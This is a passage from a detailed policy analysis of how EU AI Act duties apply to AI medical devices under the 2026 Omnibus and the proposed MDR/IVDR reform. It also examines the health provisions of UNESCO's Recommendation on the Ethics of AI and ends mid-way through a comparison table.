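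On 7 May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on a narrower change that moved only machinery to Section B. The other eleven laws in Section A, including both device regulations, stayed there. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that MedTech Europe, the German association BVMed and other industry groups had campaigned for a single path through the device rules, which the compromise did not provide. Parliament, which had voted to move medical devices less than three months earlier, approved the final text on 16 June, and the Council approved it on 29 June.

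In recital 42 of the Omnibus, EU legislators justified treating machinery differently by citing possible overlaps and the sector's "specific nature". The same reasons could apply to medical devices. A more practical explanation is that the device reform gave legislators another chance to decide how to treat them, and Taylor Wessing expects that reform to become the main forum for the question.

AI in machinery moved to the machinery law under strict conditions. The Commission must add health and safety requirements to that law that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents. These requirements must give a level of protection consistent with the Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the Act.

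### What would stop applying in Section B

Under Article 2(2), as amended by the Omnibus, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to a high-risk AI system related to a Section B product. Articles 57 to 59 also apply, but only to the extent that the product law has incorporated the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The table shows the effect on a medical device that needs a notified body.

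| AI Act provision | Device in Section A (now) | Device in Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(1): classification as high-risk | Applies | Applies |
| Articles 8–15: requirements for the system | Apply | Do not apply, unless the device rules repeat them |
| Articles 16–25: duties of providers, importers and distributors | Apply | Do not apply, unless the device rules repeat them |
| Article 26: duties of the hospital | Applies | Does not apply |
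| Article 43: conformity assessment | Notified body also checks the Act's requirements | Notified body checks only the device rules |
| Articles 57–59: regulatory sandboxes | Apply | Apply only so far as the device rules contain the Act's requirements |
| Articles 60 and 60a: real-world testing | Maker may test under Article 60 | Maker may test only if a member state allows it under Article 60a |
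| Articles 72 and 73: monitoring and serious incidents | Apply | Do not apply, unless the device rules repeat them |
| Articles 102–110: changes to other EU laws, mostly on transport | No effect on devices | No practical effect on devices |
| Articles 111 and 112: systems already on sale, and the Commission's reviews | Apply | Apply |

A device in Section B would still be a high-risk AI system, but that status would give its maker almost no duties under the Act. Those duties are supposed to come from the product law instead. In recital 27 of the Omnibus, legislators expect Section B laws to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but the recital sets no deadline.

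Even if the device rules copied all of those requirements, they would leave out hospitals' duties under Article 26 of the AI Act. That article is not among those the machinery law must reflect, and the device rules mainly regulate companies that make, import or distribute devices. If medical AI came under the device rules on the same terms as machinery, hospitals' duties would depend on national law and the manufacturer's instructions.

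Read literally, the word "only" in Article 2(2) also excludes provisions that apply to AI generally: AI literacy in Article 4, the bans in Article 5, and the duty in Article 50 to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. A court might refuse to exclude the bans, since legislators can hardly have meant to permit banned practices in medical devices. A class I app that chats with patients is normally not high-risk, so Article 2(2) does not affect it and its maker must disclose that it is AI. Oddly, on the literal reading, the maker of a class IIa app would have no such duty, even though that app may advise sicker patients.

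The same reading would remove Article 4a, the legal basis for using data on ethnicity to look for bias. The GDPR allows the use of sensitive data, including health data, to ensure the safety of medical devices, but only on the basis of a further EU or national law. Unless the reform provided one, the maker of a sepsis alarm could lose the permission it needs to check the alarm for bias between ethnic groups.

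Triage software raises a separate difficulty because it can be high-risk under both Article 6(1) and Article 6(2). Article 2(2) could be read as exempting a class IIa triage tool from all the Act's duties, including the fundamental rights impact assessment and the patient's right to an explanation. A patient could argue that the tool is still high-risk under Article 6(2), which does not depend on Annex I. The Omnibus settles only which conformity assessment such a tool follows, and only for Section A products.

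### The compromise on duplicate duties

Instead of moving medical devices, legislators added Article 2(13) to the AI Act. It allows the Commission to limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for high-risk systems under the product route. Two conditions apply:

- A Section A law must already protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty concerned.
- The limit must not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act.

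The Commission must specify the systems, the duties, and the conditions and extent of each limit in delegated acts by 2 August 2027. It adopts these rules under powers from Parliament and the Council, either of which can block an act within three months, or within six if one of them asks for more time. An act adopted on the last permitted day might therefore not enter into force until February 2028, six months before the duties begin. Taylor Wessing warns that makers have to plan for both sets of rules until then.

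Unlike Article 2(2), Article 2(13) requires a duty-by-duty comparison with the device rules. Quality management is a good candidate for a limit, because device makers already run such systems. The Commission could also limit part of the cybersecurity duty in Article 15, lifting the protection against unauthorised access, which the device rules cover, and keeping the protection against corrupted training data. It would struggle to justify limiting the duties to keep logs or examine training data for bias, because the device rules have no close equivalents.

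The exemption power in Article 2(13) cannot remove all duplication. It does not cover the monitoring duties in Article 72, although the device rules already require makers to monitor their products in use. Makers can combine the two monitoring systems but cannot use Article 2(13) to obtain an exemption. The power also does not cover the duties of hospitals in Article 26.

If devices moved to Section B, Article 2(13) would no longer apply to them. The Commission must work out by August 2027 where the Act and the device rules overlap, but it is also asking legislators to pass a reform that would make the answer irrelevant for medical devices.

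### What the reform would put in the AI Act's place

The Commission's summary of COM(2025) 1023 covers the move to Section B in a single line. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* adds that the Commission would update Annex I of both device regulations, which contains their basic safety and performance requirements, "taking into account the EU AI Act". According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD interprets this as effectively moving the Act's requirements into that annex.

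If Fischer is right, largely the same requirements would continue under another law. But an instruction to take the Act into account is looser than the one for machinery, under which the new requirements must reflect named articles and apply by a fixed date. The content of the medical device requirements would depend on how the Commission used its powers.

Other parts of the reform would affect medical software whether or not it contains AI:

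- For devices in classes IIa and IIb, the notified body would review the documentation of one representative device for a group, a category or a company's entire portfolio. It would no longer systematically review such documentation after certification.
- Certificates, which now last at most five years, would have no maximum term. Notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead.
- If a company had no safety problems, its notified body could audit it every two years, and could do so remotely.
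- Makers could use a wider range of clinical data, including published studies that have not been peer-reviewed.
- A maker and its notified body could agree in advance on a plan for future changes to a device.
- Cybersecurity would become an explicit requirement in Annex I.
- Hospitals could pass devices they had built to other hospitals when patient safety or public health justified it.

The plan for future changes would suit software that its makers retrain regularly. The change for hospitals could lead to wider use of AI that is not high-risk under the product route. For example, a system that one hospital built to advise on treatment could be used in other hospitals even though no notified body had examined it.

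### When a lower class ends high-risk status

The reform would also change some of the MDR's classification rules, including Rule 11, which covers software. According to the European Commission, the products that would fall into lower risk classes include software, reusable surgical instruments and accessories to active implants.

A device can remain high-risk after moving to a lower class, because its status under Article 6(1) depends on whether a notified body must assess it. The table shows the effect each change of class would have.

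| Change of class | Notified body needed? | If devices stay in Section A | If devices move to Section B |
|---|---|---|---|
| III to IIb, or IIb to IIa | Yes | High-risk, with the Act's duties | High-risk, with AI duties only from the device rules |
| IIa to I | No | Not high-risk by the product route | Not high-risk by the product route |
| IIa to I, with a measuring function | Yes, for the measuring aspects | High-risk, with the Act's duties | High-risk, with AI duties only from the device rules |
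| IIa to I, used for emergency triage | No | High-risk as a listed use | High-risk as a listed use |

Software that dropped from class IIa to class I would therefore usually leave the high-risk category, and its maker would assess compliance without an independent check. The only AI-specific rules still applying would be general provisions such as Article 50, whereas a move to Section B would, at least in principle, replace the high-risk duties with another set of AI duties.

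Much therefore depends on the final wording of Rule 11. After an inspection, Sweden's Medical Products Agency preliminarily concluded that AI scribes do not belong in class I. A new rule that put them there would reverse the effect of that conclusion, and a manufacturer that had just obtained a class IIa certificate would compete with products that did not need one.

A smaller change would have the same effect on diagnostic tests. Sterile class A products under the IVDR would no longer need assessment by a notified body, so any AI in them would stop being high-risk under the product route.

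### Where Parliament and the Council stand

The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reported on 5 June that member states had nearly finished a first reading of the reform. Several supported a single framework for medical AI and limits on the AI Act. Some of them also wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to write AI requirements for devices. Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices* reports that health ministers took note of the progress report on 16 June, the day Parliament approved an Omnibus that kept devices in Section A.

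Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warned of exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B or something close to it.

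On 8 December, the Council adopted its general approach, the position it takes into negotiations with Parliament. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband welcomed some of the changes but warned that fewer independent checks and weaker AI safety requirements would create gaps.

| Institution | Date | Position on medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | 16 December 2025 | Move to Section B |
| Full Parliament, first position on the Omnibus | 26 March 2026 | Move to Section B with all other Section A laws |
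| Full Parliament and Council, final Omnibus | 16 and 29 June 2026 | Stay in Section A, with Article 2(13) to limit duplication |
| Parliament's health committee, device reform | 3 December 2026 | Largely keep the Commission's proposal |
| Council, device reform | 8 December 2026 | General approach adopted; TÜV-Verband warns of weaker AI requirements |

The full Parliament must next adopt its position on the device reform. In June it was aiming to vote in early 2027. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced a December vote, but this may have been the committee's. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text. If they finish after 2 August 2028, makers will first have to comply with the AI Act in full, and most of its requirements for them may later be withdrawn.

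### The case for one set of rules

The industry mainly argues that the device rules already govern the same activities. Under those rules, a maker must identify hazards, document the device's design, prove that it works and monitor it after sale. The AI Act requires much of this again in different words, and the maker has to work out where the two texts differ. Hogan Lovells expects dual compliance to add complexity and delay products. Osborne Clarke describes the Commission's aim as uniform rules and a leaner, cheaper framework.

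Small companies have the most to lose. The Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe, about 90% of them small or medium-sized. When the Commission made its proposal, these companies depended on 51 notified bodies under the MDR. Many older devices must complete their move to the MDR by the end of 2027 or 2028, so the AI Act's duties will start to apply while notified bodies are still handling that work.

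Delays in bringing medical AI to market can also harm patients. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 more cancers a year with a new product that performed equally well. Not all of those women would benefit from earlier detection, but some would miss that benefit if the product were kept off the market.

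Defenders of the reform can also argue that the AI Act would not necessarily improve the clinical evidence, because it sets no minimum accuracy. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act more generally for overregulation and for asking too much of high-risk systems, and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real".

Double regulation is a burden, but some descriptions exaggerate it. Article 43(3) of the AI Act provides for a single conformity assessment procedure, whereas Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* refers to a "dual Conformity Assessment Procedure". The extra work comes from the additional tests and documents, the search for a qualified notified body and, for now, the lack of finished standards.

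There is also no reliable figure for what the move to Section B would save. The Commission estimates savings of more than €3 billion a year, but that figure covers all its simplification measures. It did not carry out an impact assessment, because it regarded the measures as targeted simplifications with no viable alternative. The claim that there was no viable alternative is hard to accept for the AI provisions, because Parliament and the Council have since adopted one in Article 2(13).

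### The case for keeping the AI Act's duties

Opponents can cite recital 37 of the Omnibus, in which legislators denied that the Act duplicates product laws. The device rules mainly require that a product be safe and perform as intended. A notified body may find a sepsis alarm's overall sensitivity satisfactory even though the alarm works much less well for a minority group. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the maker to look for this kind of gap.

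The Commission's case is weakest on fundamental rights. Its explanation of the reform mentions physical integrity, data protection, property, the freedom to conduct a business and access to healthcare, but not non-discrimination, the right most obviously at stake when software works less well for some groups. The reform would also strengthen Van Kolfschooten's objection about patients' rights, because it would remove makers' duty to report serious incidents that breach fundamental rights.

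The proposal would also weaken human oversight, because the device rules require makers to reduce use errors but do not require hospitals to give someone the training and authority to overrule the software. Experiments suggest, however, that clinicians already miss many of the software's errors.

The consultation gave patients little weight compared with industry. The Commission received 427 valid submissions on the device reform in September and October 2025. Companies and business associations sent 260 of them, or 61%, while non-governmental organisations sent 36 and a consumer organisation sent one. This imbalance helps to explain why so much of the Commission's summary of the responses is about cost.

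TÜV-Verband objects to combining exemptions from the AI Act with fewer independent checks. It has a financial interest in those checks, because some of its member companies are notified bodies, which are paid for assessments. But several member states were also cautious in June about the cumulative effect of the simplifications. Instead of lowering requirements for everyone, the association proposes lighter and cheaper checks for makers with a proven record of quality and safety. That would help established companies more than start-ups, which have no record yet.

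Fischer's reading of the reform suggests a possible compromise. If the Commission copied the Act's requirements into the device rules before August 2028, makers would have one law to follow and patients would keep most of the protection. The hospital's duties would still have to be set out somewhere in law. Legislators could require all this in the reform itself, as they did in part for machinery, rather than rely on the Commission to use its powers fully.

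### The mammogram reader and the sepsis alarm

The table shows how moving devices to Section B would affect Transpara, a class IIb mammogram reader, and a sepsis alarm in class IIa or higher if the Commission added no new AI requirements to the device rules.

| Duty | Kept or lost | Mammogram reader | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical evidence | Kept | Evidence that it helps to find cancer | Evidence that its scores identify sepsis |
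| Control of hazards to health | Kept | Missed tumours, needless recalls | Missed cases, too many false alerts |
| Quality and bias of training data | Mostly lost | No duty to check whether the training images represent all groups of women | No duty to justify billing codes as a sign of sepsis |
| Automatic logs | Lost | No required record of each score | No required record of alerts and who silenced them |
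| Design for human oversight | Partly kept | Use errors only | Use errors only |
| Cybersecurity | Partly kept | Unauthorised access, but not images altered to mislead the model | Unauthorised access, but not corrupted training data |
| Reports of deaths and serious injuries | Kept | After a harmful missed cancer | After a death linked to a missing alert |
| Reports of serious breaches of fundamental rights | Lost | If it fails one group of women far more often | If it fails one ethnic group far more often |
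| Oversight by the hospital | Lost | Clinic need not appoint a competent overseer | Ward need not appoint one |

Under the proposal, Transpara's maker would still need a certificate and clinical evidence, even if Transpara dropped from class IIb to IIa. Because systems already on sale are exempt, the change would mainly affect designs introduced after August 2028.

The proposal would remove more of the safeguards that matter for the sepsis alarm. The most important is Article 10, the duty most likely to have exposed Epic's reliance on billing codes before the alarm was sold. Under the device rules, a notified body could still question the definition of sepsis when reviewing the clinical evidence, but no provision would direct it to examine the assumptions behind the training data.

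The reform would also make a notified body less likely to examine the alarm at all. If the body could review one representative device for a large company's entire portfolio, it might choose an infusion pump instead. Audits could also be further apart if no safety problems had appeared, but the alarm's problems may not appear because the cases it misses may go unreported.

Moving software down to class I would remove both the outside check and the high-risk duties. That seems unlikely for software meant to detect a life-threatening condition, if the new Rule 11 still classifies software by the severity of possible harm. It is more plausible for tools whose individual mistakes seem minor, such as an AI scribe that leaves an allergy out of a patient's notes.

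## What UNESCO's Recommendation asks of health AI

Every EU country belongs to UNESCO, so the Recommendation covers their health services regardless of what the European Parliament and the Council decide about medical devices. Its health section, paragraphs 121 to 130, applies equally to software a hospital builds itself and to certified software that reads mammograms.

### Its status in law

UNESCO's two main kinds of legal text are conventions, which bind the states that ratify them, and recommendations, which are not binding. According to UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), a convention needs a two-thirds majority to pass, while a recommendation needs only a simple majority. In a recommendation, the General Conference sets out principles and norms and invites states to take "whatever legislative or other steps may be required" to apply them. UNESCO's constitution forbids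 it to intervene in matters that are essentially domestic, so it could not send inspectors to a hospital that ignored a recommendation.

Medical papers sometimes make the Recommendation sound more binding than it is. States neither sign nor ratify a recommendation, but *Physicians’ ethical concerns about artificial intelligence in medicine* describes this one as signed by 193 member states, and *All that glitters is not gold* describes it as ratified.

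Member states do have two procedural duties under UNESCO's constitution. They must submit each recommendation to their competent national authorities within a year of the session that adopts it. They must also report on what they have done, at times the General Conference sets, and the General Conference comments on the reports. A government could meet both duties by submitting the text to its health ministry and later reporting that it had made no changes.

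The Recommendation is soft law, meaning it is not binding. Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke explain in *Medical AI* that soft law can still have practical effects. Judges may cite it, lawyers may use it to interpret treaties, and legislators may later turn it into binding rules. A patient could therefore ask a court to interpret national law in light of the Recommendation.

### How UNESCO drafted it

UNESCO's General Conference commissioned the Recommendation in November 2019. Under its rules, it could not vote on a draft before its next ordinary session, two years later. *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (Kaushik, 2021) describes how the Director-General convened an expert group to write the draft, which then went to a committee of technical and legal experts. The expert group had 24 members and finished its first version in September 2020. According to UNESCO's *Final report on the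 draft text of the Recommendation* (2021), governments received a revised draft in March 2021, and their appointed experts were to meet for a week in April and another in June. The General Conference adopted the final text on 23 November 2021.

Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke report criticism of how UNESCO produces its bioethics texts. The intergovernmental committee that revises its bioethics reports has seats for only 36 member states, about a fifth of them. This objection applies less to the Recommendation, because every member state could appoint experts to the committee that negotiated it. But a text that so many governments negotiate is likely to contain phrases that each can interpret differently, and the health section has several.

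### Values, principles and policy areas

The Recommendation starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles follow:

- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
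- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- awareness and literacy
- adaptive governance that involves all the groups concerned

Most of the text applies these principles to eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being.

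Some of the rules that matter most to patients are among the Recommendation's general principles, including proportionality. As Montanari Vergallo, Campanozzi and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?*, an AI method should be appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect human rights, suit its context and rest on rigorous science. They apply this test to software that predicts how long seriously ill patients will live and picks out those who would not benefit from a hospital bed. If the company that designed it had quietly built in a financial motive, the software could violate patients' dignity even if its predictions were accurate.

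Paragraph 26 calls for a human to make the final determination when a decision may be irreversible or a matter of life and death. Under paragraph 36, people may choose to rely on AI in limited contexts, but as a rule "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". Software that automatically wrote a do-not-resuscitate order into a patient's record would clearly conflict with both paragraphs. A decision surrogate that showed its estimate to a doctor would comply with them as long as the doctor really made the decision.

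Under paragraph 38, people should know when a decision about them is based on or informed by AI, and should be able to ask for an explanation if the decision affects their safety or rights. This would cover a woman whose mammogram is read by software, who has no such right under the AI Act.

### Evidence of safety and benefit (paragraphs 121 and 122)

Under paragraph 121, states should use effective AI to improve health and protect the right to life, consistently with their human rights obligations. They should also make sure the people who build and run these systems consider the patient's relationships with family and healthcare staff. A decision surrogate that helps relatives talk about what the patient valued fits this aim better than one that makes their opinion unnecessary.

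Paragraph 122 contains the main requirement on evidence. States should regulate health AI, especially AI for mental health, so that it is "safe, effective, efficient, scientifically and medically proven". They should pay due attention to children and young people, and UNESCO strongly encourages them to involve patients in developing digital health tools.

Paragraph 122 leaves to national law what counts as "proven" and who checks it. A state could require a randomised trial, like the Swedish study of AI-supported mammogram reading in 100,000 women, or accept a maker's test on its own records. Epic had favourable figures for its first sepsis model, and a state could have accepted them as proof.

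### Six conditions for clinical AI (paragraph 123)

Paragraph 123 concerns AI that predicts, detects or treats illness. It asks states to regulate such systems by:

- (a) ensuring oversight to minimise and mitigate bias;
- (b) including the professional, patient, caregiver or service user as a "domain expert" in the development team;
- (c) paying attention to privacy, since patients may need monitoring, and ensuring that systems meet data protection rules;
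- (d) ensuring that people know about the analysis of their personal data and give informed consent to it, without preventing access to healthcare;
- (e) ensuring that humans provide care and always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, though AI may assist them;
- (f) ensuring, where necessary, that an ethical research committee reviews the system before clinical use.

Points (a) and (b) support each other. A sepsis specialist on Epic's development team might have objected to using billing codes as a sign of sepsis, and a patient might have asked whether the alarm worked equally well for everyone. But UNESCO does not specify how much bias is acceptable or how much influence the domain expert should have.

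Consent under point (d) is hard to obtain for a system that keeps learning. As Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke point out, patients can hardly give informed consent when nobody can tell them exactly how the system will use their data later. One solution is dynamic consent, in which patients decide step by step as new uses arise. Even then, if a patient withdraws consent, it may be impossible to undo what a model has learned from their data. The final words of point (d) protect people who refuse. On a natural reading, a clinic could not turn a woman away from breast screening for refusing to let software analyse her images. Paragraph 123 has no rule for unconscious patients, who cannot consent.

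Point (e) is stricter than most of the text because it contains the word "always". It matches the view of the doctors in *Physicians’ ethical concerns about artificial intelligence in medicine*, whose subtitle quotes one of them as saying "The final decision should rest with a human". But point (e) fits badly with Vara's certified software, which can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Such a report tells a woman that screening found no sign of cancer, which looks like a final decision on diagnosis. Vara could answer that screening is not diagnosis, or that paragraph 36 lets people delegate a limited task while remaining responsible for it. The second answer is stronger in principle but hard to reconcile with "always".

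There is also a medical argument against an absolute rule. Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke suggest that letting AI make decisions may be worth reconsidering under narrowly defined conditions, depending on the application and the stage of the disease, to relieve overstretched health services. If software cleared normal scans more accurately than tired radiologists, keeping humans in control under point (e) would leave some patients worse off.

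Point (f) could fill a gap, since research ethics committees usually review studies on patients, not software that a hospital buys or builds for routine care. An ethics committee might ask whether a decision surrogate should exist at all, which accuracy tests cannot settle. The words "where necessary" weaken the requirement. UNESCO does not define when review is necessary, so a government could require it for every clinical system or for none.

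### Mental health, robots and children (paragraphs 124 to 130)

Paragraph 124 calls on states to set up research on how AI may harm mental health and how to regulate those harms. It lists depression, anxiety, social isolation, addiction, trafficking, radicalisation and misinformation. UNESCO adopted the Recommendation a year before ChatGPT was released, and the concern has since become much more pressing. But the paragraph calls only for research, and a regulator would want rules, for example on what a chatbot should do when a user mentions suicide.

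The Recommendation's paragraphs on robots build on a 2017 report on robotics ethics from UNESCO's scientific ethics commission. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* describes this report, which drew on experience with surgical, therapy, rehabilitation and care robots. Under paragraph 125, states should write guidelines on how people interact with robots and how this affects people's relationships with each other. They should pay particular attention to care for older and disabled people, and to toy robots, chatbots and companion robots.

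Paragraph 126 applies the Recommendation's values and principles to robots and asks states to consider the ethics of AI in brain-computer interfaces. Under paragraph 127, users should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine, refuse the interaction and ask for a human. A nursing home resident with dementia who is given a robot shaped like a seal may forget each day that it is not alive, and a notice on the wall will not help her. Paragraph 128 asks states to raise awareness of the tendency to treat such machines as human, but does not address people who cannot retain the information.

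Under paragraph 129, states should promote research into the long-term effects of living with AI, especially on children, and into its effects on health systems and patients' health. Under paragraph 130, children and young people should have ways to take part in decisions about AI that affects their lives.

### What the Readiness Assessment Methodology measures

To put these principles into practice, UNESCO provides the Readiness Assessment Methodology for assessing countries and the Ethical Impact Assessment for assessing particular AI systems.

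A readiness assessment combines statistics, a review of national laws and institutions, and consultations with experts and other groups. It covers five dimensions. For each one, the table gives a paraphrased typical question and a finding that UNESCO (2025) reported to a United Nations commission on science and technology.

| Dimension | Typical question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Do laws and institutions allow secure, responsible data sharing? | Chile: ministries had trouble coordinating data quality and governance |
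| Social and cultural | Does the country's AI serve all groups? | Senegal: farming and environmental tools trained on data from urban, French-speaking regions failed to work elsewhere |
| Scientific and educational | Do people have the necessary skills? | South Africa: 15% had basic computing skills, against a global average of about 44% |
| Economic | How much does the country invest in research? | Indonesia: 0.2% of national income |
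| Technical | Who has access to the infrastructure? | Kenya: 17% of people in rural areas had internet connections, against 44% in urban areas |

These findings matter for health care, although none is about a medical product. Mammogram-reading software trained only on images from city hospitals could fail elsewhere for the same reason as the Senegalese tools. A rural clinic without a reliable internet connection cannot depend on software that runs on a remote server.

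In November 2025, UNESCO was carrying out readiness assessments in more than 70 countries. That figure counts work in progress, so it does not show how many governments had finished an assessment or acted on one. All five findings in the table come from outside the EU. The European Commission has also funded a trial of both tools in 18 countries, but through its department for international partnerships, which works mainly with countries outside the EU. A good result would reveal little about a hospital's software, because a hospital can buy a poor sepsis alarm even in a country with excellent laws and fast internet.

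### What the Ethical Impact Assessment asks

The Ethical Impact Assessment is a questionnaire for anyone planning to develop, buy or use an AI system, though UNESCO designed it mainly for public bodies. It first asks about the system's purpose, the reasons for using AI and the people the system will affect. It then goes through the Recommendation's principles in turn, asking about the safeguards in place and the expected benefits and harms. The team should start the assessment before committing to a system and revisit its answers as the system changes.

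The table paraphrases some of the questions and suggests what each would mean for a hospital that wants to buy triage software.

| Subject | Question | For triage software |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Could a method without AI achieve the same aim? | Would another triage nurse reduce dangerous waits as much? |
| Participation | Who will the system affect, and has the team consulted them? | Have nurses and patients' groups seen the plan? |
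| Safety | How did the developer test the system, and what happens if it fails? | Did the tests include a crowded winter night? |
| Fairness | Do the data represent the people the system will affect? | Do they include enough children and pregnant women? |
| Human oversight | Who can overrule the system? | Can a nurse move a patient up the list without a manager's approval? |
| Transparency | How will people learn about the system and challenge its results? | Whom can a patient ask about a long wait? |
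| Accountability | Who is responsible for harm? | Does the contract leave every error to the hospital? |

The first question is the most useful because it comes before the purchase. Once a hospital has signed a contract, it has little reason to find out whether a nurse would do the job better.

A team can answer every question in the questionnaire honestly and still go ahead with a bad idea, because there is no pass mark and no outside body has to approve the answers unless national law requires it.

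### The Dutch project on supervising AI

UNESCO's clearest practical role in the EU has been to help national authorities enforce the AI Act. The Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure's *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023) announced a joint project with UNESCO and the European Commission, which paid for it through a fund for public-sector reform. The project aimed to identify what kinds of institution can supervise a technology that spreads quickly through the economy.

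The project ran from December 2023 to December 2025. According to the European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities*, more than 700 civil servants from over 15 member states attended training in person, and eight specialised online modules attracted more than 200 registrations. The partners also produced a map of the steps for complying with the AI Act, a training toolkit and a board game about supervision. The project helped create a global network of AI supervisory authorities.

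The Commission reports that 97% of the participants who gave feedback found that the training met their needs. This measures satisfaction, and it is too early to tell whether those officials will supervise AI better. The three published case studies cover unemployment benefits, a chatbot for public services and the labelling of AI-generated content. An official deciding whether a sepsis alarm discriminates would find the general method useful but need clinical help from elsewhere.

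### Too general to matter?

Critics have good grounds for calling the Recommendation too general. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* cites an estimate that international bodies issued more than twenty texts on AI between 2018 and 2025, and finds that they have much in common. Another statement in favour of fairness gives doctors little new practical guidance.

Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke identify practical questions that international guidelines still left open in 2021. Must a doctor review an AI system's findings independently, or is a plausibility check enough? How much should the doctor explain to the patient about how the system works? What should the medical record include about the system's use, and when may a doctor refuse to use it? They wrote before UNESCO adopted the final text of the Recommendation, but the Recommendation's health section does not answer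 these questions either.

UNESCO replies that the Recommendation gives guidance on the "how" as well as the "what", and that other international texts lack its provisions on monitoring and its two assessment tools. The impact assessment turns broad principles into questions that a hospital can answer. The Recommendation's generality can also be defended, because a text for 193 countries has to work in places with no body able to certify medical software. Researchers have also found the broad categories usable. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in dementia research*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, sorted ethical concerns under the Recommendation's four values. Most fell under human rights and dignity or under diversity and inclusiveness, so the other two values added little in that field.

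The lack of enforcement is the more serious criticism. When UNESCO adopted the text, Audrey Azoulay, then its Director-General, said that it gave states "the responsibility to apply it at their level" and that UNESCO would ask them to report regularly. UNESCO says it helped 60 member states in 2024 to bring the principles into national laws and policies. This is evidence of effort and of demand from governments, but it does not show how many laws changed or whether any patient received safer care.

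Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), a United Nations review of UNESCO, found that the organisation has no central system for tracking its governing bodies' decisions, which weakens accountability. The finding concerns UNESCO as a whole, but this weakness leaves it poorly placed to follow up the decisions of 193 governments. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* describes a UNESCO study of companies in all sectors. In it, 31% of companies claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage. The study also found that companies sidelined ethical issues, including human rights, when managing AI risks, and disclosed information about training data unevenly.

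The Recommendation has therefore had the most effect where a separate law imposed enforceable duties. In the Dutch project, UNESCO contributed training and methods, while the duties and fines came from the AI Act. A country with no such law gets the same advice but has no legal means to make manufacturers follow it.

### The position of the United States

The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, and *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO* reproduces the letter confirming its departure. It returned in 2003 but left again at the end of 2018, so it had no vote when the General Conference adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in July 2023 and two years later announced another withdrawal, which takes effect on 31 December 2026. From then on, the US government will have no duty to report to UNESCO on how it applies the Recommendation.

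UNESCO will ask the same of European governments after the American withdrawal from the organization, and those governments can regulate American software used in their own hospitals. The withdrawal matters more in countries that lack the capacity to do so and rely on the maker's home country for supervision, because many suppliers of health software, including Epic and OpenAI, are American. UNESCO will also lose American funding, although the readiness assessments are partly protected because Japan, the European Commission and the Patrick McGovern Foundation have paid for many of them.

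## The Recommendation and the AI Act compared, duty by duty

The AI Act does not mention UNESCO's Recommendation, although legislators had time to add a reference. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, UNESCO adopted the Recommendation that November, and Parliament and the Council adopted the Act in 2024. Recital 7, which Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator* reproduces, instead states that the rules should take account of a European declaration on digital rights and the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. A Commission-appointed expert group published those guidelines in 2019, and *Recital 27* lists their seven non-binding principles: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

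All seven have close counterparts among UNESCO's ten principles. UNESCO's staff also knew the EU's work. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) cites the 2019 guidelines on why human oversight matters, and its foreword mentions the impact assessments in the draft AI Act.

The EU's 27 member states adopted the Recommendation, but the EU itself did not because it is not a member of UNESCO. Adopting it obliged the states to submit it to their authorities and report on it, whereas the AI Act obliges them to supervise companies and hospitals and penalise breaches. A hospital could comply with the Act and still fall short of the Recommendation, and nobody could fine it for that. If a national measure based on the Recommendation conflicted with the Act, a court would have to apply the Act.

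### Eight subjects

The table quotes the key words of each text. The AI Act column covers high-risk systems only.

| Subject | Recommendation | AI Act | Stricter text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and proof of benefit | Health AI should be "scientifically and medically proven" | "An appropriate level of accuracy" | Recommendation, but the MDR requires clinical evidence for devices |
| Bias | Oversight to "minimize and mitigate bias" | Data must be "relevant" and "sufficiently representative" | AI Act |
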